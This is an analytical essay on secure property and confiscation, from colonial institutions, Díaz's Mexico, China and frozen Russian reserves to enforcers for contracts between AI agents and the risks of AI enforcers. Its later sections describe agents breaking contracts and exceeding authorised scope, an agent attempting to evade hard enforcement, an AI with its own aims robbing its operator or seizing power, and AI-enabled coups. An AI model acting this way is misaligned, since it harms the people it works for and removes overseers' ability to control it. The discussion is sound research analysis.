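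The time limits on taxes worked only while the Crown had no other large source of money, and James II had been looking for one. According to Pincus and Robinson, he planned to draw a growing income from colonies in North America, the West Indies and India, with as little oversight from Parliament as possible. The Revolution Settlement did not prohibit this plan, although William abandoned it. On Cox's figures, the colonies would have had to supply about £2.2 million a year to replace all the taxes that Parliament could let lapse in the early 1690s. That was more than James's entire income, but a king who stayed out of expensive wars could have managed with much less.

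## Secure property and confiscation outside England

England's Parliament could restrain the Crown because the Crown needed its consent to raise enough money. Few poor countries today have a body with that much leverage, so it matters whether insecure property holds them back too, and whether a ruler with no parliament to fear can still make investors feel safe.

### Protection from the state and from other citizens

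In *Unbundling Institutions* (2005), Acemoglu and Johnson tried to measure separately how much growth depends on two kinds of rules. *Property rights institutions* protect citizens from the government and powerful elites, while *contracting institutions* govern agreements between ordinary citizens.

Acemoglu and Johnson's main measure of contracting institutions is the number of formalities a court requires before someone can collect on a bounced cheque. The World Bank estimated that enforcing a simple commercial debt took 495 days in the Dominican Republic and cost more than four times a year's income per head, compared with 50 days and less than 12 per cent of a year's income per head in New Zealand. For property rights institutions, Acemoglu and Johnson prefer a score from 1 to 7 for how tightly a country's political procedures constrain its chief executive.

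Rich countries do better on both measures, but they may have good institutions because they are rich. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore looked for *instruments*, which are older facts that shaped a country's institutions but should not affect its income in any other way. They took theirs from colonial history:

- **Limits on rulers.** Where European settlers died in large numbers, or where a dense local population could be put to forced labour, colonisers tended to build regimes for extracting wealth. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that weak limits on power outlasted independence.
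- **Contract enforcement.** Britain gave its colonies the common law, which requires fewer court formalities than the French civil law that most other colonies received.

The next table shows the effect of improving each kind of institution by one standard deviation, a measure of how much countries typically differ. They estimated both effects together and also expressed them in standard deviations.

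| Outcome | Tighter limits on the executive | Simpler courts |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | +1.9 | No clear effect |
| Investment | +1.2 | No clear effect |
| Private credit | +1.4 | No clear effect |
| Size of the stock market | +1.0 | +0.5 |

The first figure implies that a rise of about two points on the seven-point scale would eventually make a country more than six times as rich, while a simple comparison without the instruments implies about 1.8 times as rich. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute such gaps to errors in measuring institutions, which make simple comparisons understate the effect of institutions. But the gap could also arise because settler deaths affected income in other ways.

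Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that people can work around bad courts but not around a predatory state. A lender who can't rely on a judge can charge more interest or lend only to people he knows, but no contract can protect him from the government that enforces it. They call this a conjecture, and the survey *Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective* gives a reason to doubt it, finding that private arrangements have not historically replaced public enforcement in making markets work.

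The result also doesn't mean that a country can do without a strong enforcer. A count of court formalities shows how slow and costly it is to sue, but it is little evidence of whether the state can stop bandits. In Acemoglu's model of weak states, a ruler who can collect almost nothing has little reason to protect anyone.

More specifically, the dilemma implies that better enforcement should help less where nobody restrains the ruler. Aldashev and Zanarone found roughly this pattern in developing countries. Acemoglu and Johnson looked for a similar interaction between the two kinds of institution and found no sign of one. Their evidence supports the claim that fear of the state is harmful, but not that it cancels the benefit of good courts.

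### Do good institutions come first?

The data on settler deaths are disputed. Albouy (2012), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, found that 36 of the 64 countries in the study that introduced the data had death rates taken from other countries. He concluded that the estimates become unreliable once he corrects for such problems. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, replied that his corrections would discard almost 60 per cent of the sample, despite plenty of evidence about how many Europeans died in those places.

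Better data on death rates would not answer the objection that Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues (2004) raise in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* They argue that most of the usual measures of institutions reflect what rulers chose to do rather than what they were prevented from doing. In 1984, one widely used index ranked the Soviet Union among the ten countries with the least risk of expropriation for investors. Iran's score on the same index rose from 1 to 9 between 1982 and 1997, on a scale where 10 is the safest, although Glaeser and colleagues know of no significant new limits on its leaders.

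Acemoglu and Johnson prefer the score for limits on the executive partly for this reason. But that score is unstable too. Haiti's score rose from 1 to 6 when Jean-Bertrand Aristide won the presidency in 1990, then fell back to 1 when the army removed him. If the score measured a durable rule, it should not change this much with an election. Glaeser and colleagues also found that a country's score at the start of a decade did not predict its growth over that decade, except in the 1980s, whereas its level of schooling did.

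Some researchers suggest that European settlers may have made colonies richer by bringing their education, in which case settler deaths are weak evidence about limits on government. Acemoglu and Johnson think the causation partly runs the other way, because only countries with fairly good institutions have encouraged most people to get an education. They concede that education and institutions are so closely correlated that their data can't easily separate them.

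Between 1950 and 1980, North Korea averaged 1.71 on the seven-point scale and South Korea only 2.16, so little restrained the dictators in either country. Yet by 1980 the South was about twice as rich as the North. Glaeser and colleagues conclude that the South's dictators chose to protect property, and that democracy followed growth.

Both sides of this argument agree that investors need secure property, but they disagree about whether a country needs political limits to provide it. South Korea is good evidence that it doesn't, at least for a few decades, but Glaeser and colleagues also found that growth varied much more among autocracies than among democracies. A country that relies on its ruler's choices may get Park Chung Hee or Kim Il Sung. Their argument also leaves open why investors trusted a dictator who could have changed his mind after they had built their factories.

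### Mexico's protected few

The economic historians Stephen Haber, Armando Razo and Noel Maurer offer an answer in *The Politics of Property Rights* (2003), a study of Mexico between 1876 and 1929. In the half-century before 1876, coups and civil wars repeatedly changed the government, and whoever held power tended to seize property to pay soldiers. General Porfirio Díaz took over in 1876 and dominated the country until 1911. No court or congress could restrain him, yet investors built railways, mines, banks and factories.

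Haber and his co-authors argue that Díaz tried to protect only a few favoured firms. His government restricted competition in their industries so that they made unusually high profits, which they shared with governors, generals and other powerful people. If Díaz had robbed the firms, he would also have cut off the income of people who could make trouble for him.

Mexico's government gave the Banco Nacional de México privileges that rival banks lacked, and the bank lent to the government. In the Mexican states, the law shielded favoured banks from most competition, and politicians sat on their boards.

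The mill example shows how large the shared profits must be. The ruler gains 13 by seizing everything instead of collecting his tax of 3. Suppose the owner builds a new mill each period and pays 1 of his profit to a governor with an army. With a discount factor of 0.9, the governor's future payments are worth 9 today. The ruler could give him 9 to stay in his barracks and still come out 4 ahead. If the owner pays 1.5 instead, the future payments are worth 13.5, so the ruler would have to give the governor more than he gains from the seizure. The owner still makes a profit of 1.5.

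In the sovereign game, A pays B so that B has a reason to defend A's property against the ruler. This works even if B knows that the ruler will never confiscate B's property, but it does nothing for owners who can't pay, such as the many Mexican villages that lost their land under Díaz. The arrangement also meant higher prices and scarcer credit for the public, since the profits that bought protection came from keeping competitors out.

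The revolution that began in 1910 tested the arrangement. Haber and his co-authors found that much of the economy survived the fighting better than one would expect. Oil production kept rising until 1921, and most factories stayed intact. The banks fared far worse, because governments desperate for cash took their reserves. Armies could spend a bank's gold immediately but couldn't easily run an oil field, and the foreign oil companies also had powerful governments behind them.

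This is persuasive evidence that investment doesn't require limited government. But the theory is hard to test, because a historian who knows which firms survived can usually find someone powerful who had an interest in protecting them. The protection also lasts only while the protector holds power, so an owner whose governor falls has to find another one and may have to pay him more.

### China's local governments

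China, which began its market reforms in 1978, has grown for much longer than Díaz's Mexico did, under a party that no court or election can remove. Weingast and the economist Yingyi Qian attribute its success to decentralisation. In *Federalism as a Commitment to Preserving Market Incentives* (1997), they treat federalism as a way for a state to commit itself to letting successful businesses keep their rewards and refusing to rescue failing ones.

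During the 1980s Beijing made contracts with the provinces that fixed how much revenue they had to hand over. Many provinces could keep a large share of anything they collected beyond that, so local officials gained when local business grew. Olson called this kind of stake an encompassing interest. Many of the most successful new firms belonged to townships and villages, whose governments had good reason to shield them from higher officials. Local governments also knew much more than Beijing did about what these firms earned, which made it hard for Beijing to take the firms' income.

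Hongbin Cai and Daniel Treisman reject this account in *Did Government Decentralization Cause China's Economic Miracle?* (2006), finding no convincing link between decentralisation and China's growth. They argue that the reforms resulted from a contest in Beijing between leaders who favoured markets and leaders who didn't. If they are right, local experiments succeeded because national leaders backed them.

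China also lacked one of Weingast's conditions, a division of powers that the centre can't change at will. The Communist Party appoints provincial leaders and can dismiss them. In 1994 Beijing replaced the revenue contracts with a new tax system, and the central government's share of government revenue rose from about 22 per cent to about 56 per cent in a single year. Provinces that had relied on the old contracts could not challenge the change in court.

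China's growth continued after Beijing had taken back much of the money from the provinces. Decentralisation may well explain why local officials helped business in the 1980s, but it explains much less well what has restrained Beijing since. The party expects to remain in power and so has a stake in future taxes, which would explain that restraint at least as well. Weingast's defenders can point out that Beijing softened the change by guaranteeing the provinces roughly their previous revenue, which suggests that it still had to bargain with them.

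### Too many rulers

Dividing power among local authorities can make property less safe. In *Freedom and Growth* (2000), the historian Stephan Epstein argues that the main obstacle to growth in Europe before 1750 was that states were too weak to overrule the lords, towns and guilds within them. Each had the right to tax trade or exclude outside competitors, and each would have lost by giving up that right alone, even if all would have gained by giving up their rights together.

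River tolls show the problem. Suppose the number of barges on a river equals 100 minus the total toll, and each lord along the bank sets the toll that earns him the most, given what the others charge.

| Lords on the river | Toll charged by each | Total toll | Barges | Revenue of all lords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 9 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 900 |

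Nine lords together charge merchants almost twice as much as one lord would, but earn little more than a third as much. Each ignores the trade that the others lose because of his toll. A king strong enough to abolish their tolls and charge 50 himself would leave merchants better off, even if he were just as greedy.

This seems to contradict Weingast's argument that competition between governments protects markets. The difference is that a merchant can avoid the greedier lord if he can choose between two rivers, but must pay both lords if they are on the same river. Competition therefore helps only if someone keeps the routes open, which is why Weingast requires a common market. Epstein's evidence suggests that in much of Europe nobody was strong enough to do so.

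In *Fiscal Centralization, Limited Government, and Public Revenues in Europe, 1650–1913* (2009), the political scientist Mark Dincecco classed a state as centralised once its national government began to collect taxes uniformly across its territory, and as limited once its parliament gained a lasting right to control the budget each year. He dated England's centralisation to the Norman Conquest and its limited government to 1688. He found that France centralised during its revolution but did not have a lasting limited government until 1870.

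Dincecco found that centralised and limited regimes collected significantly more revenue than fragmented and absolutist ones. This counts against the idea that a state has to be weak to be safe, since states controlled by parliaments could take more from their citizens. But higher revenue doesn't show that property was secure or that the economy grew, and many of the regime changes coincided with wars and industrialisation, which also raise taxes. The comparison with France suggests why other countries might gain little by copying the settlement of 1688. England's Parliament took control of a tax system that already covered the whole country, whereas a French parliament in 1688 would have faced provinces with their own privileges.

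### Russia's reserves in Europe

Even governments with firm limits on their power may be tempted to take property during a war. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union immobilised about €210 billion that Russia's central bank kept in EU member states. Most of it is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities and cash for banks, investors and governments. The freeze stopped Russia from using the money but did not transfer it to anyone else.

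In 2025 the European Commission proposed a "reparations loan" for Ukraine backed by frozen Russian assets. Ukraine would repay the loan only if Russia paid reparations. The Commission denied that this was confiscation, since Russia would keep its legal claim to the money. But the claim would be worth much less to Russia if it had to pay reparations before it could collect.

Belgium feared it would bear the losses if the plan failed and, according to The Brussels Times' *EU* (2026), doubted that other countries would share the risk. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia also opposed the plan, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Russie rejette les réparations pour l'Ukraine et fragilise le prêt* (2026) reports. In December 2025 EU leaders instead agreed to borrow €90 billion on the markets and lend it to Ukraine. They also kept the Russian assets immobilised indefinitely.

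The EU does use the profits that Euroclear earns by investing the money. By October 2026 Euroclear had handed over about €8 billion of them for Ukraine, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026). The EU maintains that these profits never belonged to Russia.

Euroclear's most immediate fear is insolvency. Mediafax's *„Încă nu există o soluție miraculoasă* reports that its chief executive, Valérie Urbain, said the company would go bankrupt if the EU transferred the assets without also taking over Euroclear's obligation to repay Russia. She wanted permanent guarantees from member states. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay the Russian central bank 18.2 trillion roubles, about $250 billion at the time. Euroclear doesn't recognise the ruling, but Freedom Bunker's *Moscow Threatens ‘Painful Response’ If Europe Seizes Russian Assets*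 (2026) notes that Russia could try to enforce it against Euroclear's assets in Russia-friendly countries such as China or Kazakhstan.

Russia can also retaliate against European property it controls. In January 2026 it expropriated €2.1 billion from the Austrian bank Raiffeisen, according to the Kyiv Independent's *The EU loophole Russia is using to free its oligarchs from sanctions*. The threat of such retaliation gives European governments a reason for restraint unrelated to their constitutions.

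Euroclear also worried about its reputation. Urbain warned in 2025 that investors outside Europe would see the loan as confiscation, whatever the Commission called it. Other central banks might then move their reserves elsewhere, even if they thought confiscation unlikely. If keeping reserves in Europe is worth an extra 0.2 per cent a year, a central bank that cares only about the average result will leave once it puts the chance of losing everything above 0.2 per cent a year. The investor in the mill example could accept a chance of up to 23 per cent, because he had much more to gain.

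But other governments may not think the precedent applies to them. If they believe Europe would take reserves only from a state that had invaded its neighbour, most will consider their own reserves safe. Depositors have not fled so far. Euroclear reported record business income in 2026, after holding the frozen money for more than four years. This is some evidence against the worst fears, but it concerns only a freeze, which a peace agreement could still reverse.

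In July 2026, while the dispute continued, the EU let courts in member states order claimants to drop lawsuits in Russia or stop trying to enforce the resulting judgments anywhere. Russia's central bank challenged this in September as interference in its case against Euroclear, according to Эксперт's *ЦБ обвинил Евросоюз в изменении законов ради вмешательства в спор с Euroclear*. The EU can reasonably say that it is protecting a European company from a court that Moscow controls, but foreign depositors may also notice how quickly the law changed.

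On 18 November 2026 the Commission proposed another loan to Ukraine of up to €45 billion for 2027. The EU would again borrow the money on the markets, but would reserve the right to use the immobilised assets for repayment. Slovakia, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Bulgaria said they would not take part. On 2 December Russia's foreign ministry repeated that Russia would pay no reparations. If Russia holds to that, the EU will eventually have to repay the loans itself or take the assets.

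## The enforcer that contracts between AI agents assume

Euroclear could freeze Russia's reserves because it already held them. Anyone who enforces contracts between AI agents, programs that choose their own actions to reach a goal, will need similar control over something the agents or their owners value. Much of the research on such contracts assumes that someone has this control and that using it costs nothing.

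### How agents learn to make contracts

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied agents that learn by trial and error to increase a numerical score, called their reward. Each agent cares only about its own reward, so a group of them can all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The proposed remedy is a *learned contract*, an agreement that changes the agents' rewards according to what they do:

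1. One agent proposes a rule that sets how much reward will pass between the agents for each thing they might do.
2. The other agents accept or refuse, and the rule takes effect only if all of them accept.
3. The agents act.
4. The environment, which is the program that runs their simulated world, moves reward between them as the rule requires. One agent's payment is another's gain, so the transfers add up to zero.

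Suppose agents A and B share a polluted river. Cleaning costs an agent 3 and gives each of them a benefit of 2. A proposes that any agent that doesn't clean must pay 2 to the other.

| What happens | Rewards of A and B without the contract | Rewards with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Only A cleans | −1 and 2 | 1 and 0 |
| Only B cleans | 2 and −1 | 0 and 1 |
| Neither cleans | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

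Without the contract, each agent gets 1 more by not cleaning, whatever the other does, so the river stays dirty. The contract changes the payoffs so that each agent gets 1 more by cleaning.

A could also demand an extra 0.9 from B whenever both clean. B would still accept, because 0.1 is better than the 0 it gets without a contract. Since A can keep almost all of B's gain, A wants the contract that produces the largest total. Christoffersen and colleagues proved more generally that if the agents can see everything relevant and have a rich enough set of contracts to choose from, every *subgame-perfect equilibrium* produces the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent would gain by departing from its strategy at any stage. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agents divide the reward fairly.

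In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues showed that a richer set of contracts also raises total reward when the agents can't see everything, though not necessarily to the maximum. They tested the method in simple one-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources.

Agents in these models can't break a contract. An agent can leave the river dirty, but it can't withhold the 2 it then owes, because the environment deducts the payment. The environment is the *external enforcer*, the party outside the contract that carries out its payments and penalties. It charges no fee and has no interests of its own. An enforcer like this would also get the mill built, since it could make the ruler return anything he took above 3. The theorem therefore shows how much agents could gain from a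 perfect enforcer, but not how they could find one.

The proof also gives the enforcer a great deal of power. If an agent departs from the agreed plan, the contract in the proof fines it the most it could earn in the whole game. In the river example, any fine above 1 would make cleaning worthwhile. But if the agents played 100 rounds, each could earn up to 200, so the contract would set a fine of 200 to prevent a breach worth 1. This is harmless if the enforcer never makes a mistake, but otherwise an honest agent could lose much more than the fine needed to prevent a breach.

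### Keeping the enforcer and removing it

More recent experiments use large language models, which can negotiate in ordinary language. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play a board game in which each square costs a coloured chip and neither player has all the colours. Players could promise to pay for each other's later moves. Without a contract, they failed to make 32 per cent of the promised payments on average, and the failure rate ranged from 1 per cent for one model to 94 per cent for another.

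The game could also enforce a contract by transferring the chips automatically. This raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal 79 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent without a contract. When the contract stayed in ordinary language and another model judged which moves it covered, both reached the goal only 46 per cent of the time. Wyse and colleagues think this was mainly because the players relied too much on the contract and stopped making the extra trades they needed.

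This enforcer is powerful too. If a player can't hand over a chip it has promised, its score drops to 0. A player who takes the shortest route using only its own chips finishes with 70 points, so a player can lose 70 points for failing to hand over a chip worth 5.

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested agents with no enforcer to make them pay or deliver. The agents negotiated a catering contract and then carried it out over several weeks of changing prices, spoiled food and lost deliveries. In 16 to 90 per cent of episodes, agents broke the contract while the other side was keeping it. They did so even when the contract was easy to keep. Prompts that told agents not to do this, or that set out institutional incentives against it, reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent.

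Prompts clearly reduce defection, but the other party usually can't see what an agent's owner has told it to do. The agents in this experiment also earned significantly less when they defected less, so an owner might prefer to leave the prompt out.

### What a real enforcer would need

A real enforcer has to find out what the agents did, whereas the environment in the learned-contract model has this information automatically. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) uses contracts that only transfer reward, partly because rules that dictate actions can be harder to specify or enforce. But if a transfer depends on an action, someone still has to observe that action.

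Even an agent's use of computing resources can be hard to measure in time to enforce a limit. Ye and Tan's *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes contracts that limit how many tokens, or small pieces of text, an agent may process. The enforcer learns how many tokens a request to a language model used only when the request is complete. If an agent has used 9,000 of its 10,000 tokens and its next request takes 4,000, the enforcer can block later requests but can't prevent the 3,000-token overrun.

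The enforcer also needs control over assets or access. A training program can change an agent's reward, but a deployed agent usually receives no reward that could be reduced, so a penalty has to fall on something else, such as its owner's money or its access to a marketplace. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) points out that the law doesn't generally treat an AI agent as a person who must answer for a breach, although the people or companies behind it may be liable. The paper adds that a legal duty wouldn't by itself give the agent a reason to care.

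A boycott like the one in the law merchant model may not work either. Wyse and colleagues note that people can start and stop agents at will, so an agent may not have a lasting reputation to protect. A cheat with an unpaid judgment could return under a new name. Someone who controlled which agents may register could prevent this, but could also shut out honest agents.

Finally, the agent must not be able to avoid the loss. *Agent Contracts* distinguishes soft enforcement, which tells an agent how much of its budget remains and relies on it to comply, from hard enforcement, in which software outside the agent intercepts its actions and can halt it. In incidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026, agents exceeded their authorised scope. An enforcer therefore can't safely depend on soft enforcement, and hard enforcement has to withstand an agent that tries to evade it. An operator with that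 much control could just as easily halt an agent that had broken no rule.

### The five premises applied to this enforcer

The papers on learned contracts don't apply Weingast's dilemma to their enforcer. In the next table, the middle column describes Christoffersen and colleagues' model, and the right column is inference.

| Premise | Learned-contract model | Real enforcer (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
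| It needs the power to impose a loss on the strongest party | True, and the proof uses a very large fine | True, and the party may try to evade it |
| It can use that power on parties that have broken nothing | False, because the environment applies only the agreed rule | True if the operator can change the rule or the records |
| It will sometimes gain by doing so | False, because all transfers go to other agents | True if it can keep what it takes or favours one of the parties |
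| No higher authority prevents it | Does not arise | Usually false while courts can compel the operator |
| Parties foresee this and invest less | Does not arise | Probably true of owners, less clearly of agents |

A company that runs a marketplace for agents is therefore more like a medieval guild than a sovereign, as long as courts can compel it.

The last premise could fail in a way that makes confiscation more attractive. Agents trained only with an honest enforcer have never experienced confiscation, so they may go on accepting contracts from a dishonest one. The investor in the mill example foresees what the ruler will do, so he keeps his 10 instead of building. An agent that didn't foresee it would keep building mills for the ruler to take until the agent's owner noticed.

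### Holding only a deposit

A deposit can limit what an enforcer takes, even if the enforcer is dishonest. Suppose an agent could gain 40 by breaking a contract and the enforcer catches 80 per cent of breaches. The penalty must then be at least 40/0.8 = 50 to deter a breach. The agent's owner deposits 50 and keeps another 950 where the enforcer can't reach it.

An honest owner who values the contract at 5 and cares only about the average result can accept up to a 10 per cent chance (5/50) that the enforcer wrongly seizes her deposit of 50. If the enforcer could take all 1,000, she could accept only a 0.5 per cent chance (5/1,000). The deposit deters the breach equally well, and it lets her rely on an enforcer that is 20 times as likely to seize wrongly.

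If the enforcer keeps a forfeited deposit, it profits from false accusations. Paying the deposit to the other party to the contract removes the enforcer's motive but gives that party a reason to complain falsely.

A deposit caps each owner's loss separately, so an enforcer that holds 50 from each of 1,000 owners could still take 50,000. The deposit also has to rise with the possible gain from a breach. If the agent could gain 5,000 by misusing private data, the owner would have to deposit 6,250, which is more than she has. A deposit also doesn't protect outsiders, such as a company whose computers the agent breaks into. In such cases an enforcer needs to block the action, because it can't collect a large enough penalty afterwards.

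### Smart contracts and programs that read each other

A *smart contract* is a program that carries out an agreement automatically, usually on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. It can hold the deposit of 50 and release it according to its code, so no single company decides who gets the money. But anyone with a key that can change the code can still take the deposit.

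Smart contracts also have a limited reach. Ciliberto and colleagues observe that they bind only what happens on a blockchain, while many agreements concern things outside it, such as bookings and documents. Someone has to tell the program whether a hotel room was booked. The program can verify who sent the report, but not whether it is true. A false report can therefore cause an honest agent to lose its deposit, but nothing more.

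Another way to make a promise binding is to build it into the agent's program. In *program equilibrium*, which the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004, each party submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts. A party might submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. The other party then gains nothing by submitting a program that cheats, because the first program would not cooperate with it. Nobody has to impose a penalty, but the parties still depend on someone to run the programs they submitted without substituting others.

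### Proof-carrying contracts

In October 2026 Ciliberto and colleagues proposed a system that prevents breaches instead of punishing them. Two parties sign a contract in a formal language. It sets out clauses that must always hold and a goal the agent must reach to collect payment. The agent runs inside the *Airlock*, an isolated program that handles all its requests to act. Each request must include a mathematical proof that the action will keep to the clauses. The Airlock works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

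Let C(s) mean that the situation s satisfies the clauses, and let D(s, s′) mean that the action could lead from s to s′, either when it ends or while it is under way. For every s that satisfies the clauses and fits what the agent can see, it must prove that

D(s, s′) implies C(s′), for every s′.

The agent must also prove that the Airlock's description of its tools covers the action. Otherwise D would allow no outcomes, and an action with completely unknown effects would pass the test. Since the world may change while the agent prepares its proof, the proof has to allow for a limited number of steps the Airlock might take in that time.

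In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may spend at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate and book only hotels rated at least 7. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. If the agent has spent €900, it can prove that a booking costing at most €1,000 stays within the budget, but it can't prove this for one that might cost €1,200.

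During the job, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, send the passport to an address in a malicious email, and collect the fee before the visa arrives. The agent can't supply valid proofs for any of these requests, so the Airlock rejects all three without having to work out why the agent made them.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the clauses hold from the contract's start until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. The Airlock starts paying the fee only if the agent has achieved the goal. If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock starts either the payment or the agreed termination, such as a refund, by that date. They have also published computer-checkable versions of the proofs.

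The guarantees depend on several assumptions, none of which concerns the agent's honesty:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and the Airlock runs as designed.
- The Airlock's own steps, including starting the contract, keep to the clauses.
- The description of each tool covers everything that could happen while the tool is in use.
- The Airlock's records match the world.
- The clauses provide the protection that the parties want.
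- The agent has no way to act on the world except through the Airlock.

Some of these assumptions are hard to satisfy. A contract might require a flight and a hotel but forget to require that their dates match. Hotel ratings come from an "expert" that the parties choose in advance, which can be a language model with a fixed prompt, and a hotel could write its description to win a high score. The system also doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the job, because the agent may not find the proofs it needs. Ciliberto and colleagues leave it to later work to test the system's practical cost and to design deposits or insurance to cover losses if an assumption fails.

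These guarantees restrain the agent, so readers have to infer the remaining powers of the Airlock's operator from the assumptions. Before signing, the parties use *remote attestation*, in which the computer's hardware certifies what software it is running. This should stop the operator from secretly installing a version that sends the operator the fee. But the parties then have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

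The operator could still switch the computer off. The refund depends on the Airlock running, so the fee and the passport could then be stuck there, and the operator might demand money to release them. The operator could also refuse to serve some customers. Exclusion would matter little if they could easily go elsewhere, but it could be a severe penalty if most trade between agents went through one company.

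If the operator found a way around the hardware's protection, it could take everything in the Airlock's custody. The €2,000 limit would not stop it, because that limit applies only to the agent's requests. If the Airlock held the password to a bank account containing €20,000, the family could lose all of it. They could limit the loss by giving the Airlock access only to a prepaid account containing €2,000. The most money they could then lose, including the agency's fee, is €2,300, though the operator would also have their passport.

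## What could restrain an AI enforcer

People who rely on a system like the Airlock need something to restrain its operator as well as the software, because the operator might be able to take what the system holds. If an AI enforcer does whatever its operator orders, the operator is the ruler and the AI replaces his bailiffs. An AI that acts on its own aims is itself the ruler, and may rob the operator too.

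### A ruler who does not need his subjects' work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served their citizens partly because they needed people to run the economy, pay taxes and fill armies. This gave governments reason to educate citizens and extend their political rights. On the paper's account, that reason could weaken without an AI seizing power, if AI does more and more of the work until the state gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits.

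AI that replaced most human labor would remove the stationary bandit's reason to leave his subjects something. Suppose a ruler with a discount factor of 0.9 collects 30 a year from people who would stop working if he robbed them. Their future taxes are worth 30 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 270 to him today, so he leaves their savings of 100 alone. If AI reduces what he collects from them to 3 a year, their future taxes are worth only 27, and he gains by taking the savings, even if his total revenue has risen.

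A ruler who used AI as his enforcer would still need the people who build and run the machines. If he needs them to keep investing, he has a reason to protect their property, much as Porfirio Díaz protected his favoured firms in Mexico, but this gives him no reason to protect anyone else's.

The closest precedent is the *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that such a state depends less on its citizens and can buy the loyalty of its elites and army. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, makes the same comparison and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have shared much of their oil income. So a ruler who doesn't need to tax his people may still give them money, but he can also stop. Kulveit and colleagues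 warn that if the state redistributes the income from AI, it will gain economic power over its people, who will lose the economic power they had over it.

*Position* recommends that governments adopt a robot tax, which it calls a token tax, before they lose their reason to care about citizens. But a later government could keep the tax and repeal the spending it funds. The tax would also add to the problem it is meant to solve by making the state less dependent on workers.

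*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did much of the work, the restraint would weaken but might not disappear. The ruler in the example leaves the savings alone as long as he collects more than about 11 a year from their owners.

An AI with aims of its own may have no use for taxes, but it needs electricity, chips and repairs. As long as people supply these, it has a reason not to ruin them, similar to the reason a ruler who depends on taxes has not to ruin taxpayers.

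### Orders that machines carry out

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could help a small group seize power, because a leader who can use machines to carry out orders needs fewer willing people. Suppose an order for an illegal seizure has to pass through ten officials, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of refusing. The order gets through about 35 per cent of the time. If machines that never refuse replace eight of the officials, it gets through 81 per cent of the time.

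Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to find AI officials attractive, because an AI under proper control would not build its own power base or challenge orders out of conviction. AI surveillance might also let a state stop unrest before the unrest puts pressure on the government. In the two-group game, A and B could then neither remove the sovereign nor find out whether the other was willing to try.

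A ruler who relies on AI risks losing power to it. One participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use people to control it, so an AI with other aims could take power for itself. This is Weingast's dilemma from the ruler's side, because an AI strong enough to protect him from his subjects is also strong enough to depose him. A cautious ruler therefore has a selfish reason to keep some human soldiers, though one who fears a rival may rely on AI despite the risk.

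### Can an AI have a reputation?

People trust an enforcer for its good record only if they expect it to keep behaving the same way. If the operator retrains or replaces the AI, the old record is poor evidence about the new version. An unchanged AI may be more predictable than a king, who ages and is succeeded by his son. But its behaviour also depends on its instructions, so people would need to know that those had not changed either.

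If the AI only follows orders, a boycott can restrain it only by hurting its operator. That may work on a company that needs customers, but it won't work on a state that doesn't need the people it robs. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also doubt that reputation could replace formal law. Reputation works well in small communities where the same people keep dealing with each other, but Salib and Goldstein expect an economy with advanced AI to consist largely of complex, arm's-length dealings.

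An AI with aims of its own might value a good reputation if that kept it in office. Its operator's power to replace it restrains it directly, but also gives it less reason to care about its future reputation. Suppose the AI has a discount factor of 0.9 and expects a one-in-three chance each year of being replaced. Its effective discount factor is then 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, at which the ruler in the mill example took everything.

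### Building obedience to law into the enforcer

The best argument for AI enforcers is that people can design them. Engineers can read an AI's instructions, test it in thousands of invented cases and deny it powers it doesn't need, whereas nobody could inspect Charles I's intentions. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that enforceable contracts could even let people use systems they can't inspect while limiting the authority they give them.

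*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says governments should verify that agents will obey the law, even when someone instructs them not to, before giving them any government power. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains that the agents would have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

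An AI that refuses illegal orders could restore the refusals that disappear when machines replace officials. A human bailiff may obey an illegal order because he expects his colleagues to obey it, a problem that disappears if every copy of an AI refuses. But copies also tend to fail together, so an order that deceives one will probably deceive them all.

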